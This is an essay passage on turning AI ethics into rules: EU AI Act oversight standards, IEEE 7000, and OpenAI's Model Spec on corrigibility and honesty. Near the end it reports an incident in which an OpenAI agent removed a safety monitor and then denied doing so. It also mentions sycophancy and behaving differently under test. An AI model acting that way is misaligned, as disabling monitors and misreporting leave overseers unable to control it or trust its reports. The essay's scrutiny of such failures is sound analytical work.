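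ISO/IEC 42005 covers one part of this work, the impact assessment. It advises organisations on when to carry one out, who should approve it and what to record, including the system's purpose, its data, the people it affects, and its reasonably foreseeable benefits and harms. It also suggests setting thresholds for sensitive uses that need closer review, but leaves organisations to decide where those thresholds lie.

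The EU's AI Act (2024), which regulates AI by the risks it poses, requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. A provider is whoever develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. The Commission decided that the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 was not sufficient for this purpose, partly because the two texts define "risk" differently. In ISO's management standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty, which an organisation normally judges against its own objectives, while in the AI Act it combines the probability of harm with its severity. If a company profited from exhausting its workers, that would clearly be a risk under the Act but perhaps hardly one under ISO's definition. The two approaches overlap somewhat, since ISO/IEC 42001 also requires managers to consider people outside the company. But BSI (2026), the British standards body, lists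 further gaps, including the lack of any provision for reporting serious incidents.

JTC 21 therefore wrote a new standard, EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life. It too is a standard for organisations, whereas the Commission's checklist for reviewing harmonised standards calls for requirements on a product's design and properties, and for tests that others can reproduce. For EN 18286 this is defensible, since the law requires a management system. The remaining standards have to set more requirements for products. This is harder for AI than for helmets, because skulls are much alike, while the accuracy a program needs depends on whether it recommends films or reads X-rays.

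### The IEEE 7000 process

IEEE 7000, published in 2021, gives engineers a way to handle ethical values while they design a system. It resembles value-sensitive design, but an organisation can claim conformity with the standard. Suppose a software company is designing a program that fills Saturday night warehouse shifts at a day's notice by predicting which workers will accept. The team would go through five processes, the last running alongside the others.

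1. It explores the context. The team describes how people will use the program and whom it will affect, including people who never touch it, such as the workers' children.
2. It elicits values and ranks them. The team asks stakeholders what good or harm the program might do (a utilitarian question), how it might affect people's character (a question from virtue ethics) and what duties it might breach. Managers may mention reliability, and workers may mention rest and fairness. The team groups the answers into a few core values, ranks them, has senior managers endorse the result and keeps it in a register.
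3. It turns values into requirements. Under fairness, the team might write that short-notice nights must fall evenly on everyone able to work them.
4. It designs against the risk of failure. The program might breach that requirement by always asking the people who never refuse. The team could respond with a cap, so that nobody gets a second short-notice night within three weeks, and then test whether the cap works.
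5. It manages transparency. Somebody has to tell the stakeholders, in terms they can follow, what the team did about their concerns.

An auditor can trace the three-week cap back through this record to the workers who asked for fairness, which is an improvement over a principle published on a website. The second process uses moral theories only as prompts, so the engineers don't have to decide which one is true. Clouser and Gert, who wanted one unified theory, would probably object that this leaves the engineers no principled way to rank the answers.

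They would have a point, because IEEE 7000 doesn't prescribe which values must take priority. A team that ranks reliability first and fairness fifth can go through the same five processes, drop the cap and also claim conformity.

### Human oversight from 2019 to 2026

In 2019, a group of 52 experts appointed by the European Commission published the non-binding *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The first of the seven requirements was human agency and oversight, which the group based on respect for human autonomy. The aim, according to In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, was to make humans "the final arbiter on how these systems are used". The group described three arrangements, in which a person can intervene in every decision ("in the loop"), monitor the system and step in when necessary ("on the loop"), or decide when and whether to use the system ("in command"). It added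 that a system needs more testing and stricter governance when people can exercise less oversight over it.

Article 14 of the AI Act turned part of the ethical guidance on human oversight into law. It covers only high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, and requires providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. That person must also be able to disregard or reverse a result and stop the system safely. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

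The article sets a numerical requirement in one place. If a system identifies someone remotely, for example by matching a face on a street camera, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with an exception for some police and border work. Elsewhere, the article does not define "effectively".

JTC 21 has been trying to fill that gap. It first planned a single standard covering logging, transparency and human oversight. VDE, a German association of electrical engineers, expected this standard to deal with oversight measures and the competence of the people carrying them out. By July 2026 the committee had split the text into three parts. The third, the draft prEN 18229-3, deals with oversight and, according to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, isn't specific to any sector.

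The draft's contents, published in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) by DIN, the German standards body, show that the committee found much to add. The draft has clauses on how quickly a person must react, on overload, and on what to do if nobody could technically intervene in time, and it distinguishes continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review after the event. It also covers testing for automation bias, which goes beyond the Act's requirement that people remain aware of it.

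A manager can correct an unfair shift offer the next morning, so reviewing the offers afterwards may be enough. Reviewing decisions afterwards would be useless for a program that controls a chemical plant. An alarm and a trained operator might be enough there if the danger builds over ten minutes, but not if it builds in a second.

| Stage | What people settle | What they leave to the next stage |
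| --- | --- | --- |
| Guidelines of 2019 | People should keep the final say, in one of several ways | Which systems, whose duty, and any penalty |
| Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk systems; what the overseer must be able to do; two people for remote identification | What counts as effective |
| Draft standard | Kinds of measure, reaction time, tests for bias, ways to intervene | Which measures suit a particular system |
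| Provider | The alerts, controls and instructions for one product | Who will use them, and with how much time |
| Employer or other user | Names, training and working hours | What the overseer decides on the night |

A lot can go wrong in the last two rows. The law firm DLA Piper describes cases in which a governance document keeps a person "in the loop", but in practice that person has little time or information. A reviewer with seven hours to check 600 rejected job applications has 42 seconds for each. She may have a stop button, a training certificate and full legal power to override, and still miss most of the mistakes.

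### What applies in December 2026

According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission first asked for standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. In 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late.

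| Date | What applies |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans, such as those on certain manipulative systems |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules, and enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans added by the amendment |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring (first planned for August 2026) |
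| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (first planned for August 2027) |

Article 14 is therefore law, but no provider has to comply with it yet. Only one of the requested standards, EN 18286 on quality management, is finished. CEN and CENELEC published it in July, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The human oversight draft was open for public comment in Germany until 7 October. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards office, listed 35 unfinished JTC 21 projects in July, including drafts on risk management, bias, data quality and cybersecurity. ISO and IEC are preparing separate guidance on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105. The Commission hasn't requested standards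 for general-purpose models, which include the large language models behind chatbots. It refers providers of these models to a code of practice, which doesn't give them the same legal presumption.

(JTC 21 has also finished EN 18274, a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists.)

In the meantime, governments have gone back to guidelines. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, issued its *Human oversight guideline* (2025) to help companies until the standards arrive, and planned to revise it as they do. This guideline came after the law and borrowed from a draft standard, so the sequence doesn't always run from vague guidelines through law to precise standards.

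A company that wants advice on AI already has more than it can read. In April 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, which draws on over 1,200 papers, reports and other resources. The guide links broad recommendations to steps an organisation can take, and states which team should probably take each step and at what stage, from planning to later improvement. It also reports that organisations still struggle to adopt AI successfully and that useful research easily gets lost.

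This suggests that much of the gap between guidance and implementation comes from not finding the relevant guidance or not assigning someone to carry it out. A good index helps with both problems, but it helps less with judgements. For example, a warehouse company can look up who should test its scheduling program, but it still has to judge how many Saturday nights it can fairly ask one person to work.

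### The mandate of standards bodies

If the law requires "effective" oversight and a standards committee decides that reviewing decisions afterwards is enough, some people will live with a wrong decision until the review. Critics object that this is a moral choice and that nobody elected the committee to make it. The European Court of Justice strengthened their argument in 2016, when it held in *James Elliott Construction* that harmonised standards form part of EU law.

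In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the EU's ombudsman that the Commission was failing to make the process transparent and accountable. *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns* reports that, of 143 JTC 21 members the group had examined earlier, 55 per cent represented companies or consultancies and 9 per cent civil society. The European Commission (2025) acknowledged in January of that year that industry had a majority, but said the committee had more than 200 experts. It later told the ombudsman that, according to a questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because the committee may have changed, some people may not have answered the questionnaire, or an "independent" may be a consultant.

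Outsiders can't easily check participants' affiliations, because the committee's code of conduct forbids participants to reveal one another's without consent. Even the Commission can see only which national body appointed each expert.

After the ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025, the Commission responded to the wider criticism by distinguishing oversight from drafting. It said that it can reject a standard that falls short of the law, and that the European Parliament or a member state can object to one, but that drafting is a private activity based on consensus. It also argued that turning law into specifications takes technical knowledge, which companies have. That is a good reason to involve engineers in the drafting, but it doesn't give them special authority to decide how long a job applicant should wait for someone to correct a mistake.

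One remedy is wider participation, and JTC 21 has gone further with it than most committees. European bodies for consumers, trade unions, small businesses and environmental groups follow its work. The consumer body, ANEC, helped to draft EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). A trade unionist has led the task group on inclusiveness, which helps to produce ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), a public guide to the drafts. But the unions' EU grant averages €366,000 a year and has to cover standards of every kind, not just AI, and none of these organisations can vote when the national bodies decide. Committees that work by consensus also tend to favour whoever can attend every meeting and bring a finished text.

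Another remedy is disclosure. The complainants wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that such a rule would exclude every company that makes AI systems. That is true, but the committee could publish who employs its members without excluding anyone. It could also explain its value choices so that readers could dispute its reasoning, for instance by stating why it thought a review after the event was enough for some systems and who would be harmed if that judgment was wrong.

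Readers also need access to the text of the standards. Euronews (2024) reported a ruling that an "overriding public interest" justified disclosing harmonised standards, which national bodies normally sell. The Commission reads the ruling as covering finished standards with legal effect, and says it must refuse to release the papers behind a draft because their release would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. DIN sells the draft standard on human oversight from €105.20, although BSI offers it online for comment.

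The inquiry closed on 25 November 2026 without a finding of maladministration, according to the case record published with the reply of the European Commission (2026). The ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, nevertheless asked the Commission to be more open about how EU standards for AI are developed (European Ombudsman, 2026). The rules may still change, since the Commission has proposed a new regulation on standardisation. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) discusses the proposal from the software industry's perspective.

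Legislators could also set the moral thresholds themselves, as they did when they required two people to confirm a match from a street camera, so that voters know whom to blame for the number. *Making digital regulation work* (2025), a study of the draft standards, lists thresholds among the problems of putting the Act into practice, along with tight deadlines and the price of standards. A parliament can't set an error rate for every kind of program, and a single rate for all of them would be foolish. But it could set the few numbers that decide who bears serious harm and leave the rest to committees. For fairness measures, where a number can settle a dispute between groups of people, this seems clearly better than leaving the choice to whoever attends the committee meetings.

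### Hard and soft ethics

In 2018 the philosopher Luciano Floridi distinguished two uses of ethics. Hard ethics helps to make or change the law. His examples include the moral case against apartheid and the case for an Icelandic law that makes employers prove they pay men and women equally. Soft ethics applies the same values to what an organisation should do beyond complying with the law. Kant is often credited with the rule that "ought" implies "can". Floridi adds that in soft ethics "ought" also implies "may", so soft ethics never requires a company to break the law.

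Soft ethics makes sense only where the law is reasonably good. A firm in apartheid South Africa that complied first and then considered its values would have begun by obeying unjust laws. Floridi had the EU in mind, where he thought legislation such as the GDPR provided a decent starting point.

Harmonised standards complicate his division, which suggests that people settle the law first and companies then consider what more they should do. Until JTC 21 says what effective oversight involves, a provider can't be sure where compliance stops. The committee's members are doing hard ethics because they are shaping what the law means in practice, even if many of them consider it engineering.

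### A rota that conforms

Can an organisation meet every requirement and still act wrongly? In the earlier example of the program that fills Saturday night shifts, the company might have left out the three-week cap. A warehouse has 100 workers and needs 20 each Saturday. If they took turns, each would work one Saturday in five. Instead, the program finds 25 people who hardly ever refuse and gives them 16 of the 20 places, so each of them works about two Saturdays in three. The other 75 share the remaining four places, so each works about one Saturday in 19.

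Suppose a day's notice is legal in this country. The provider's quality management system conforms to EN 18286, and in following IEEE 7000 the provider ranked reliability above fairness. The employer has told the workers how the program operates. A trained manager with enough time reviews every rota and may change it. The impact assessment records that some people will work more nights than others, and a director has signed a statement that this is acceptable because anyone can say no.

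The manager changes nothing because the program correctly predicts that these 25 people will accept. Several have short contracts that they believe the company won't renew if they refuse. Human oversight is good at catching false predictions, but this prediction is true. Using it is wrong because the company gets reliable Saturday staffing from people who are afraid to say no.

A defender of standards could reply that this company doesn't really conform, because the AI Act protects fundamental rights, which in the EU include fair working conditions, and a court might reject the director's judgement. But the court would then have to decide what is fair to the workers. The director got that question wrong, and an auditor checking for a signed assessment didn't have to answer it. The reply also doesn't help in a country whose law doesn't cover such rotas.

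The company may have done nothing wrong. Some of the 25 may want the extra pay, and sharing the nights equally would cut their income. The program can't distinguish a worker who wants the money from one who fears for her job, because both accept. The manager could find out by asking the workers, preferably through a union or someone else who has no say over their contracts. If they accept out of fear, a union might campaign for a legal right to refuse short-notice work, which would be hard ethics. Even without such a law, the company could promise in writing that refusals won't count when contracts come up for renewal, hide refusals from the managers who decide, and pay enough for Saturday nights that some of the other 75 volunteer.

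## How do AI developers turn ethics into rules for their models?

An AI developer that makes a promise about its model's conduct has to train the model until the conduct matches, whereas a company that promises not to penalise workers for refusing shifts relies on managers who understand the promise's purpose. Several developers publish a behaviour document that describes how their models should act. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that Microsoft published one in September.

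These documents are works of applied ethics whose readers include AI models as well as people. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) consists mostly of direct instructions to the model, with short sample replies that OpenAI labels as compliant or as violations. Yet OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) names people as the main audience, because employees, users and policymakers need a text they can read and dispute.

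### The Model Spec

OpenAI published the first Model Spec in May 2024 and the eighth edition on 29 October 2026. The core of the document is the chain of command, which assigns a level of authority to every rule in the Spec and every instruction from a user or developer (here, a customer who builds a product on OpenAI's models). When two conflict, the model should follow the one with higher authority.

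| Level | Who can change the rule | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Root | Nobody in the conversation | Cooperate when authorised people stop or correct the model |
| System | OpenAI | Rules that vary with the product or the user's age |
| Developer | The developer | Default settings for a product |
| User | The user or developer, by saying so | "Do not lie" (2025 edition) |
| Guideline | Anyone, even by implication | Avoid swearing, unless the user wants a realistic pirate |

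OpenAI puts as many rules as it can at the lowest level of authority, to avoid paternalism. In the 2025 edition of its Model Spec, it told the model to do nothing when two root rules conflict. Doing nothing is safer for a chatbot than for an agent partway through a task, such as one that has just closed the first of two valves at a chemical plant.

The October 2026 edition keeps this ranking but arranges the rules under five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains:

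- Faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI calls the foundation, means understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it.
- Minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of an action.
- Honesty and transparency mean being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and how certain it is.
- Facilitating human agency means helping people to grasp their own situation, make their own decisions and carry them out.
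- Care means considering everyone whom the work affects, keeping to the norms of the setting or profession, and doing a reliable job. (This doesn't help where a profession disagrees about its own norms, as translators do.)

The firm boundaries are mostly prohibitions, such as bans on using the models for terrorism, child abuse, mass surveillance or building weapons of mass destruction. The new edition of the Model Spec adds a root rule that the model must remain "corrigible", or open to correction. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese comparison of the two latest editions, the model must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or stop it, even when it is confident that they are wrong. It may object through proper channels, and it can still refuse to help somebody build a bomb.

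OpenAI also removed most of its detailed guidance on style so that the model can adapt to each person's preferences. Some of the old headings concerned formatting or brevity in voice conversations, but others were "Be warm" and "Love humanity". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that loving humanity isn't a style. That seems right, since concern for people should not vary from user to user as paragraph length can. The value of care replaces some of what OpenAI removed, but it mostly describes conduct, while "Love humanity" described a motive.

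Much of the new text requires judgement about what people want. In one example, a user who once asked the model not to let her order sweets on impulse tells it to order a lava cake. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model places the order without comment, which ignores her earlier request, or flatly refuses, which gives that request too much weight. The model should ask whether she wants to make an exception or wait a while before deciding.

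### Rules of action and traits of character

Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's Model Spec as deontological principles and rules of action, and contrasts it with Anthropic's constitution, which emphasises character and virtue. He thinks OpenAI's revision has widened the contrast. According to *SpecEval* (2025), which tests whether models follow such documents, Anthropic has described training its Claude models against a constitution of behavioural principles and instilling traits like curiosity and open-mindedness.

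A model can start from the duty that applies, as in deontology, or from what a person of good character would do, as in virtue ethics. A rule against lying specifies which sentences the model should avoid. Honesty as a trait is supposed to give it a reason to avoid them, and to correct false impressions that no rule covers. But two good traits can lead to different replies, just as two principles can.

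### A mourner's question

Suppose a man tells his wife that her chest pain is probably indigestion, and she dies of a heart attack that night. A week later he asks a chatbot whether she would have lived if he had called an ambulance. She might well have lived. May the model tell him that nothing could have saved her?

The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids models to lie. The rule covers untrue statements and the deliberate withholding of facts that would materially change what the user believes. It also covers white lies meant to make someone feel better. In OpenAI's example, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks if she will ever forgive him. The model may sympathise and suggest ways to rebuild trust, but it may not assure him that she will. In March 2026, OpenAI explained that the model should be polite but not tell white lies that could amount to flattery and go against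 the user's interests.

So a rule forbids the comforting falsehood, and the model has to use judgement for the rest of its reply. It could tell the husband that earlier treatment saves some people, that nobody can know whether it would have saved her, and that chest pain often has a harmless cause, so his guess was not careless. Leaving out the first point would come close to a lie of omission, because he asked about it. Reciting survival rates by the minute would be truthful, but probably cruel unless he asked for them.

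The ban has exceptions, because it is only a user-level default. If the husband writes "Tell me I couldn't have saved her, even if it isn't true", he has overridden it. Arguably the model then doesn't deceive him at all, since he no longer expects the truth. (OpenAI treats invented statistics for a satirical article in the same way.)

More troubling, a developer can override the rule without the user's knowledge. One of OpenAI's examples concerns a company that hides which model its chatbot runs on. If a user asks, the chatbot complies with the company's wishes by replying that it isn't sure. By the same logic, a grief-counselling app could instruct the model to tell every mourner that nothing would have helped. OpenAI warns that developers who mislead people may break its usage policies, but the mourner would have no way of knowing that the app had changed the rule.

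The 2025 edition even permits the model to lie to protect confidential instructions. In another example, OpenAI has confidentially told the model never to use the word "delve", and a user asks whether it has seen such an instruction. The compliant answer is a false "NO". OpenAI's reason is that if the model refused to answer whenever a guess was correct, a user could eventually reconstruct the whole secret. This is a good reason to protect a recipe for a chemical weapon, but a poor one to hide a ban on "delve". It is also odd that a model may lie to protect a preference about vocabulary but not to comfort a bereaved husband.

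A developer that relied on character would need another way to settle the husband's case. Honesty and compassion are both virtues, and many decent people would tell him that nothing could have saved his wife. A developer that told its model only to be honest and compassionate would leave the model to decide which trait should prevail. To ensure that every mourner got the same answer, the developer would need to add something that works much like a rule.

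One good argument for forbidding models to tell white lies doesn't depend on any particular moral theory. Suppose mourners ask a model whether an ambulance would have saved the person they lost. In half of these cases it would have made no difference, and the model can tell which. If the model never lies, a mourner who is told "nothing could have saved her" can raise his confidence in this from 50 per cent to 100. If the model says the same to everyone, a mourner who knows this learns nothing from the answer and stays at 50 per cent. The white lies therefore take comfort away from the people for whom the sentence is true. A friend who lies once does little damage of this kind, but a model answers a great many mourners according to one policy. Most of them will never read the Model Spec, so the lie might still console them, but a developer that publishes its policy can hardly count on their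 ignorance.

### The case for rules and the case for judgement

Rules make a model's conduct more predictable. OpenAI argues that a public description of how a model should behave lets people tell whether surprising behaviour is a fault or a deliberate choice, and gives researchers a list of things to test. It also gives staff in different departments a common vocabulary. A model usually has little information about a user's circumstances, so a rule can remove the need to guess.

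Rules are also harder to argue around. In one of the 2025 examples, a user requests erotic writing, which OpenAI's policies forbade at the time, and asks why he can't have it. The model is allowed to explain the policy. In a reply that OpenAI marks as a violation, the model decides that he has made a good case and agrees to write it. It is reasonable for a person to change her mind after hearing a good argument, but a model talks with millions of people, and some will keep trying arguments until one works.

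OpenAI argues that even a highly intelligent model needs detailed rules, because "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" in ethics. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", the model would make every choice itself, and people would have nothing definite to debate.

The best-known argument against rules is the uncodifiability thesis, which holds that no finite set of rules could cover every case. Rules also go out of date. OpenAI's Model Spec once advised models to show their working before answering a hard calculation, but the company says later models learned to do this without the advice. The August 2026 revision removed more guidance written for models that didn't reason before replying, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

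Training a model on a rule may teach it something else. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Suppose trainers show a model many comforting lies told to mourners and mark them all as violations. The model might learn not to lie to mourners, or it might learn not to comfort them, since both lessons fit the examples. Adding replies that are both warm and truthful, marked as acceptable, would help distinguish the two lessons. Training a model to have certain character traits has the same weakness, because a model trained to be compassionate might learn to flatter people instead.

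OpenAI tries to get some of the benefits of both. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that more capable models need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address. The new edition also limits this judgement. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it warns that a model that follows instructions only literally fails where people most need it, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgement with its own. If a user wants to send an angry email, the model may point out that he might regret it, but it may not treat that prediction as a decision he has already made.

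This approach sensibly has the model use judgement to understand people and follow rules about whose decision counts. It is less clear that the document teaches this judgement well. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, and so don't show the model what to do in difficult cases. A casuist could defend clear cases as fixed points for comparison, but they are useful only if there is one on each side of the line and they differ in the way that matters. The lava cake example does this quite well because it marks both extremes as wrong.

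### Do models follow the documents?

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec. *SpecEval* cites the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, despite the Spec's rule against sycophancy.

In March, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented OpenAI's own set of tests for its Model Spec. The tests use a small number of representative scenarios to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible. A copy of the instructions for running them, *model spec evals*, shows a sample run with 587 scenarios, in which GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, scored 0.703 on style. Another model, apparently GPT-5, graded the answers.

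OpenAI reports that its newer models broadly comply better than its older ones, though it says a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by rules it wrote after training them. Using a model as the grader makes the test inexpensive to repeat for each new release. But a grader from the same company may share the tested model's misunderstandings. For example, if both had learned that comforting a grieving person is a violation, the grader would give a cold reply full marks.

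A model that passed all 587 scenarios could still fail many times in use. If the scenarios were a random sample of similar conversations, its true failure rate could be as high as 0.5 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), or about half a million failures in 100 million such conversations. The scenarios aren't a random sample, however, because the testers chose them to cover the document.

Ordinary use provides other evidence. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so, as Constantin recounts. Undermining supervisors and then giving them a false account is far more serious than telling a white lie. One incident can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a developer can write a clear rule about honesty and still release or test an agent that breaks it. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* calls this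 kind of observation behavioural evidence and distinguishes it from process evidence, which concerns what the developer did to make its models comply. It finds significant gaps in both.

Outsiders need evidence about the process because a test result may not show why a model passed. OpenAI's Model Spec now tells models to treat the side effects of their actions as real, even when a task looks like a simulation or a test, unless someone explicitly instructs them otherwise. OpenAI's reason is that tests measure safety properly only if a model behaves the same way in training, in tests and in use. It is hard to test whether a model follows this instruction.

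### Can models apply a principle to a new case?

A model could follow the Model Spec on every tested point and still be bad at moral reasoning. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that most tests of moral competence measure something else, namely whether a model's answers match what people value. They call this the moral value problem and define it as predicting

P(*j* | *q*, π),

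the distribution of judgements *j* that a population π would give on a moral question *q*. In the moral norm problem, a model receives a question and a moral theory *T*. It has to produce a judgement and a justification *r* that validly derives the judgement from the theory's principles and the relevant features of the case.

Suppose 70 per cent of people think it is all right to lie to the bereaved husband by saying that nothing could have saved his wife. A model that approves of the lie 70 per cent of the time solves the value problem perfectly, even if it can't give one valid reason. A model that starts from Kant's prohibition of lying and correctly concludes that the lie is wrong solves the norm problem, but its conclusion differs from most people's view. The Model Spec could also replace *T*. An adherence test would then check the model's judgement but may not check its justification.

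Kierans and colleagues think that many researchers confuse the two problems because psychology already offers convenient questionnaires. One popular questionnaire measures how much someone cares about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity and liberty. But a utilitarian, a Kantian and a virtue ethicist can all care about harm and still disagree about the husband. The "LLM Ethics Benchmark" of 2025 defines moral reasoning as weighing considerations and applying principles, but it scores models with this same framework of values.

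Models also give conflicting answers when the form of the question changes. In a 2024 study that Kierans and colleagues describe, models answered one questionnaire about abstract values and another about concrete violations. Their answers were consistent within each questionnaire but conflicted between the two. The privacy tests showed a similar gap between what models endorse and what they do.

The paper compares nine benchmarks on three further criteria: whether they use a shared vocabulary of norms, whether they evaluate the model's reasoning, and whether they test its ability to notice morally relevant facts. None meets all three. Three of them do evaluate reasoning:

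- MoralLens (2025) sorts a model's reasons into 16 types, linked to consequentialist and deontological theory.
- MoReBench (2025) marks the reasoning against criteria written for each scenario. It adjusts for length so that long answers gain no advantage, but this can reward a model for satisfying the criteria while revealing little of its reasoning.
- PhilosophyBench (2026) groups the model's reasons and classifies them by theory.

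Noticing the relevant facts may be the hardest part. In the husband's case, it could matter that he sounds suicidal, that he is a doctor, or that he is deciding what to tell his children. Test designers can reward a model only for noticing facts they thought of, but a good adviser sometimes notices one they missed.

The paper recommends that experts in several moral traditions write out what each theory requires, so that tests can share one standard. This would make results easier to compare, but it assumes that a sound moral judgement can be derived from a theory. Toulmin's commissioners reached sound verdicts on research with children while giving incompatible theoretical reasons, and some of them might have failed a test of whether their verdicts followed from their theories. The proposal to mark the reasoning separately from the verdict partly addresses this problem. Testers could also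 adopt the commissioners' approach by asking a model which settled case the new one most resembles and what would change its answer.

### By what authority does a company decide?

OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is its own goal and not one that its model should pursue by itself, because a model that chose which instructions to obey on that basis would put the company in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But OpenAI also bans the model from telling white lies, even to comfort a mourner. That is a moral judgement too, one that many conscientious people reject and that nobody elected OpenAI to make. OpenAI can make fewer such judgements by letting users change the rules, but it still has to decide how the model responds to users who haven't changed them.

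OpenAI could appeal to the market, as it does when it trusts that developers who restrict their users too much will lose customers. Competition probably works well for matters like tone, but it works badly for honesty, because people often enjoy flattery and a company that sold comforting lies might do very well. The Model Spec has also listed protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among its three main goals, which is ordinary for a company but gives the drafters an interest in how the rules turn out. However, OpenAI has publicly committed to designing replies to benefit the user, not to increase revenue or time spent on the site, and anyone can hold it to that.

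Any OpenAI employee may propose changes to the text, dozens have written parts of it, and staff from research, safety, law, policy and other departments approve the result. OpenAI was pleasantly surprised that staff often reach real consensus once they write down a trade-off precisely. Toulmin's commission had a similar experience, but more than half of its members came from outside science, while OpenAI's drafters all work for the company whose product they regulate. They know how models fail, which outsiders often don't, but that gives them no special insight into what a bereaved person deserves.

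Public input could correct for that. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* reports a pilot in which more than 1,000 users gave feedback on how models follow the Spec, with early signs of improvement. OpenAI says it has made many changes because of public feedback, and it has asked people where they disagree with the balance in the new edition. However, OpenAI still decides which suggestions to adopt.

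If 60 per cent of a random sample of 1,000 people favoured white lies to mourners, the figure for the whole population would probably be within three percentage points of that. Using the result to set the rule would still be a value judgement. Most of the respondents wouldn't be in mourning, and the 40 per cent who wanted the truth could reasonably ask why a majority should decide what a chatbot tells them about their own dead. Public input seems more useful for finding objections that the drafters missed, especially if the company publishes its reasons for rejecting any of them.

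Letting users choose avoids the majority problem. Someone could tell the model in advance whether she wants bad news gently or in full, much as patients write advance directives. But a person in shock is unlikely to look for the setting, and many people never will. Carroll and colleagues found that ethical labels made almost no difference to 47 per cent of their participants. The company's default will therefore decide most cases. Users also can't consent on behalf of others. If the husband asks the model for a letter telling his daughter that nothing could have saved her mother, his preference for comfort doesn't settle what she should believe.

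Each method suits a different part of the husband's case. He should be able to choose how much detail he hears. Drafters can defend a default rule against false comfort by explaining that white lies would make true comfort worthless, and they should ask bereaved people what the drafters have overlooked. The worst gap is that a grief-counselling app can turn the default off without telling users. OpenAI could close it by requiring any developer that turns the default off to tell users before their first conversation.

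## Do ethical guidelines change what people build?

A rule that grief-counselling apps must warn mourners about comforting lies protects nobody unless developers follow it. Counting ethical guidelines is easier than finding out whether anyone acts on them, which takes experiments, surveys and inspections. Mittelstadt (2019) makes the best-known case for doubting that guidelines change what people build, in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*. He thinks principles have influenced medicine, the source of most AI ethics principles, because medicine has four things that AI development lacks: common aims, a professional history, proven methods for putting principles into practice, and accountability.

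### The comparison with medicine

Doctors share the aim of promoting their patients' health, and they have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. When a company builds a program to score loan applicants, the bank, its shareholders and the applicants want different things, and the company's duty is to its own shareholders. Hospitals and drug companies also face financial pressures, but Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation stops them from sacrificing patients to their finances. This contrast has probably changed least since 2019. The EU's AI Act gives developers many duties, but it doesn't require them to put a loan applicant's interests before their own.

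Medicine also has a long record of failures, some of which led to specific duties. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazis' experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report followed the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. AI developers now have failures to study too, such as the program that rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White ones, but it is harder to name a resulting duty that every developer would recognise. According to Mittelstadt, this is partly because developers come from many disciplines, a large team may share responsibility for one fault, and developers may never meet the people whom the fault harms.

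By 2019, researchers had tried methods for building values into technology mainly in universities, where they didn't have to ship a product. Teams can now choose from several standards and procedures, including IEEE 7000. But Mittelstadt asked for proven methods, and some of the newest proposals, such as Xu and colleagues' scheme for companion chatbots, were published without being tested.

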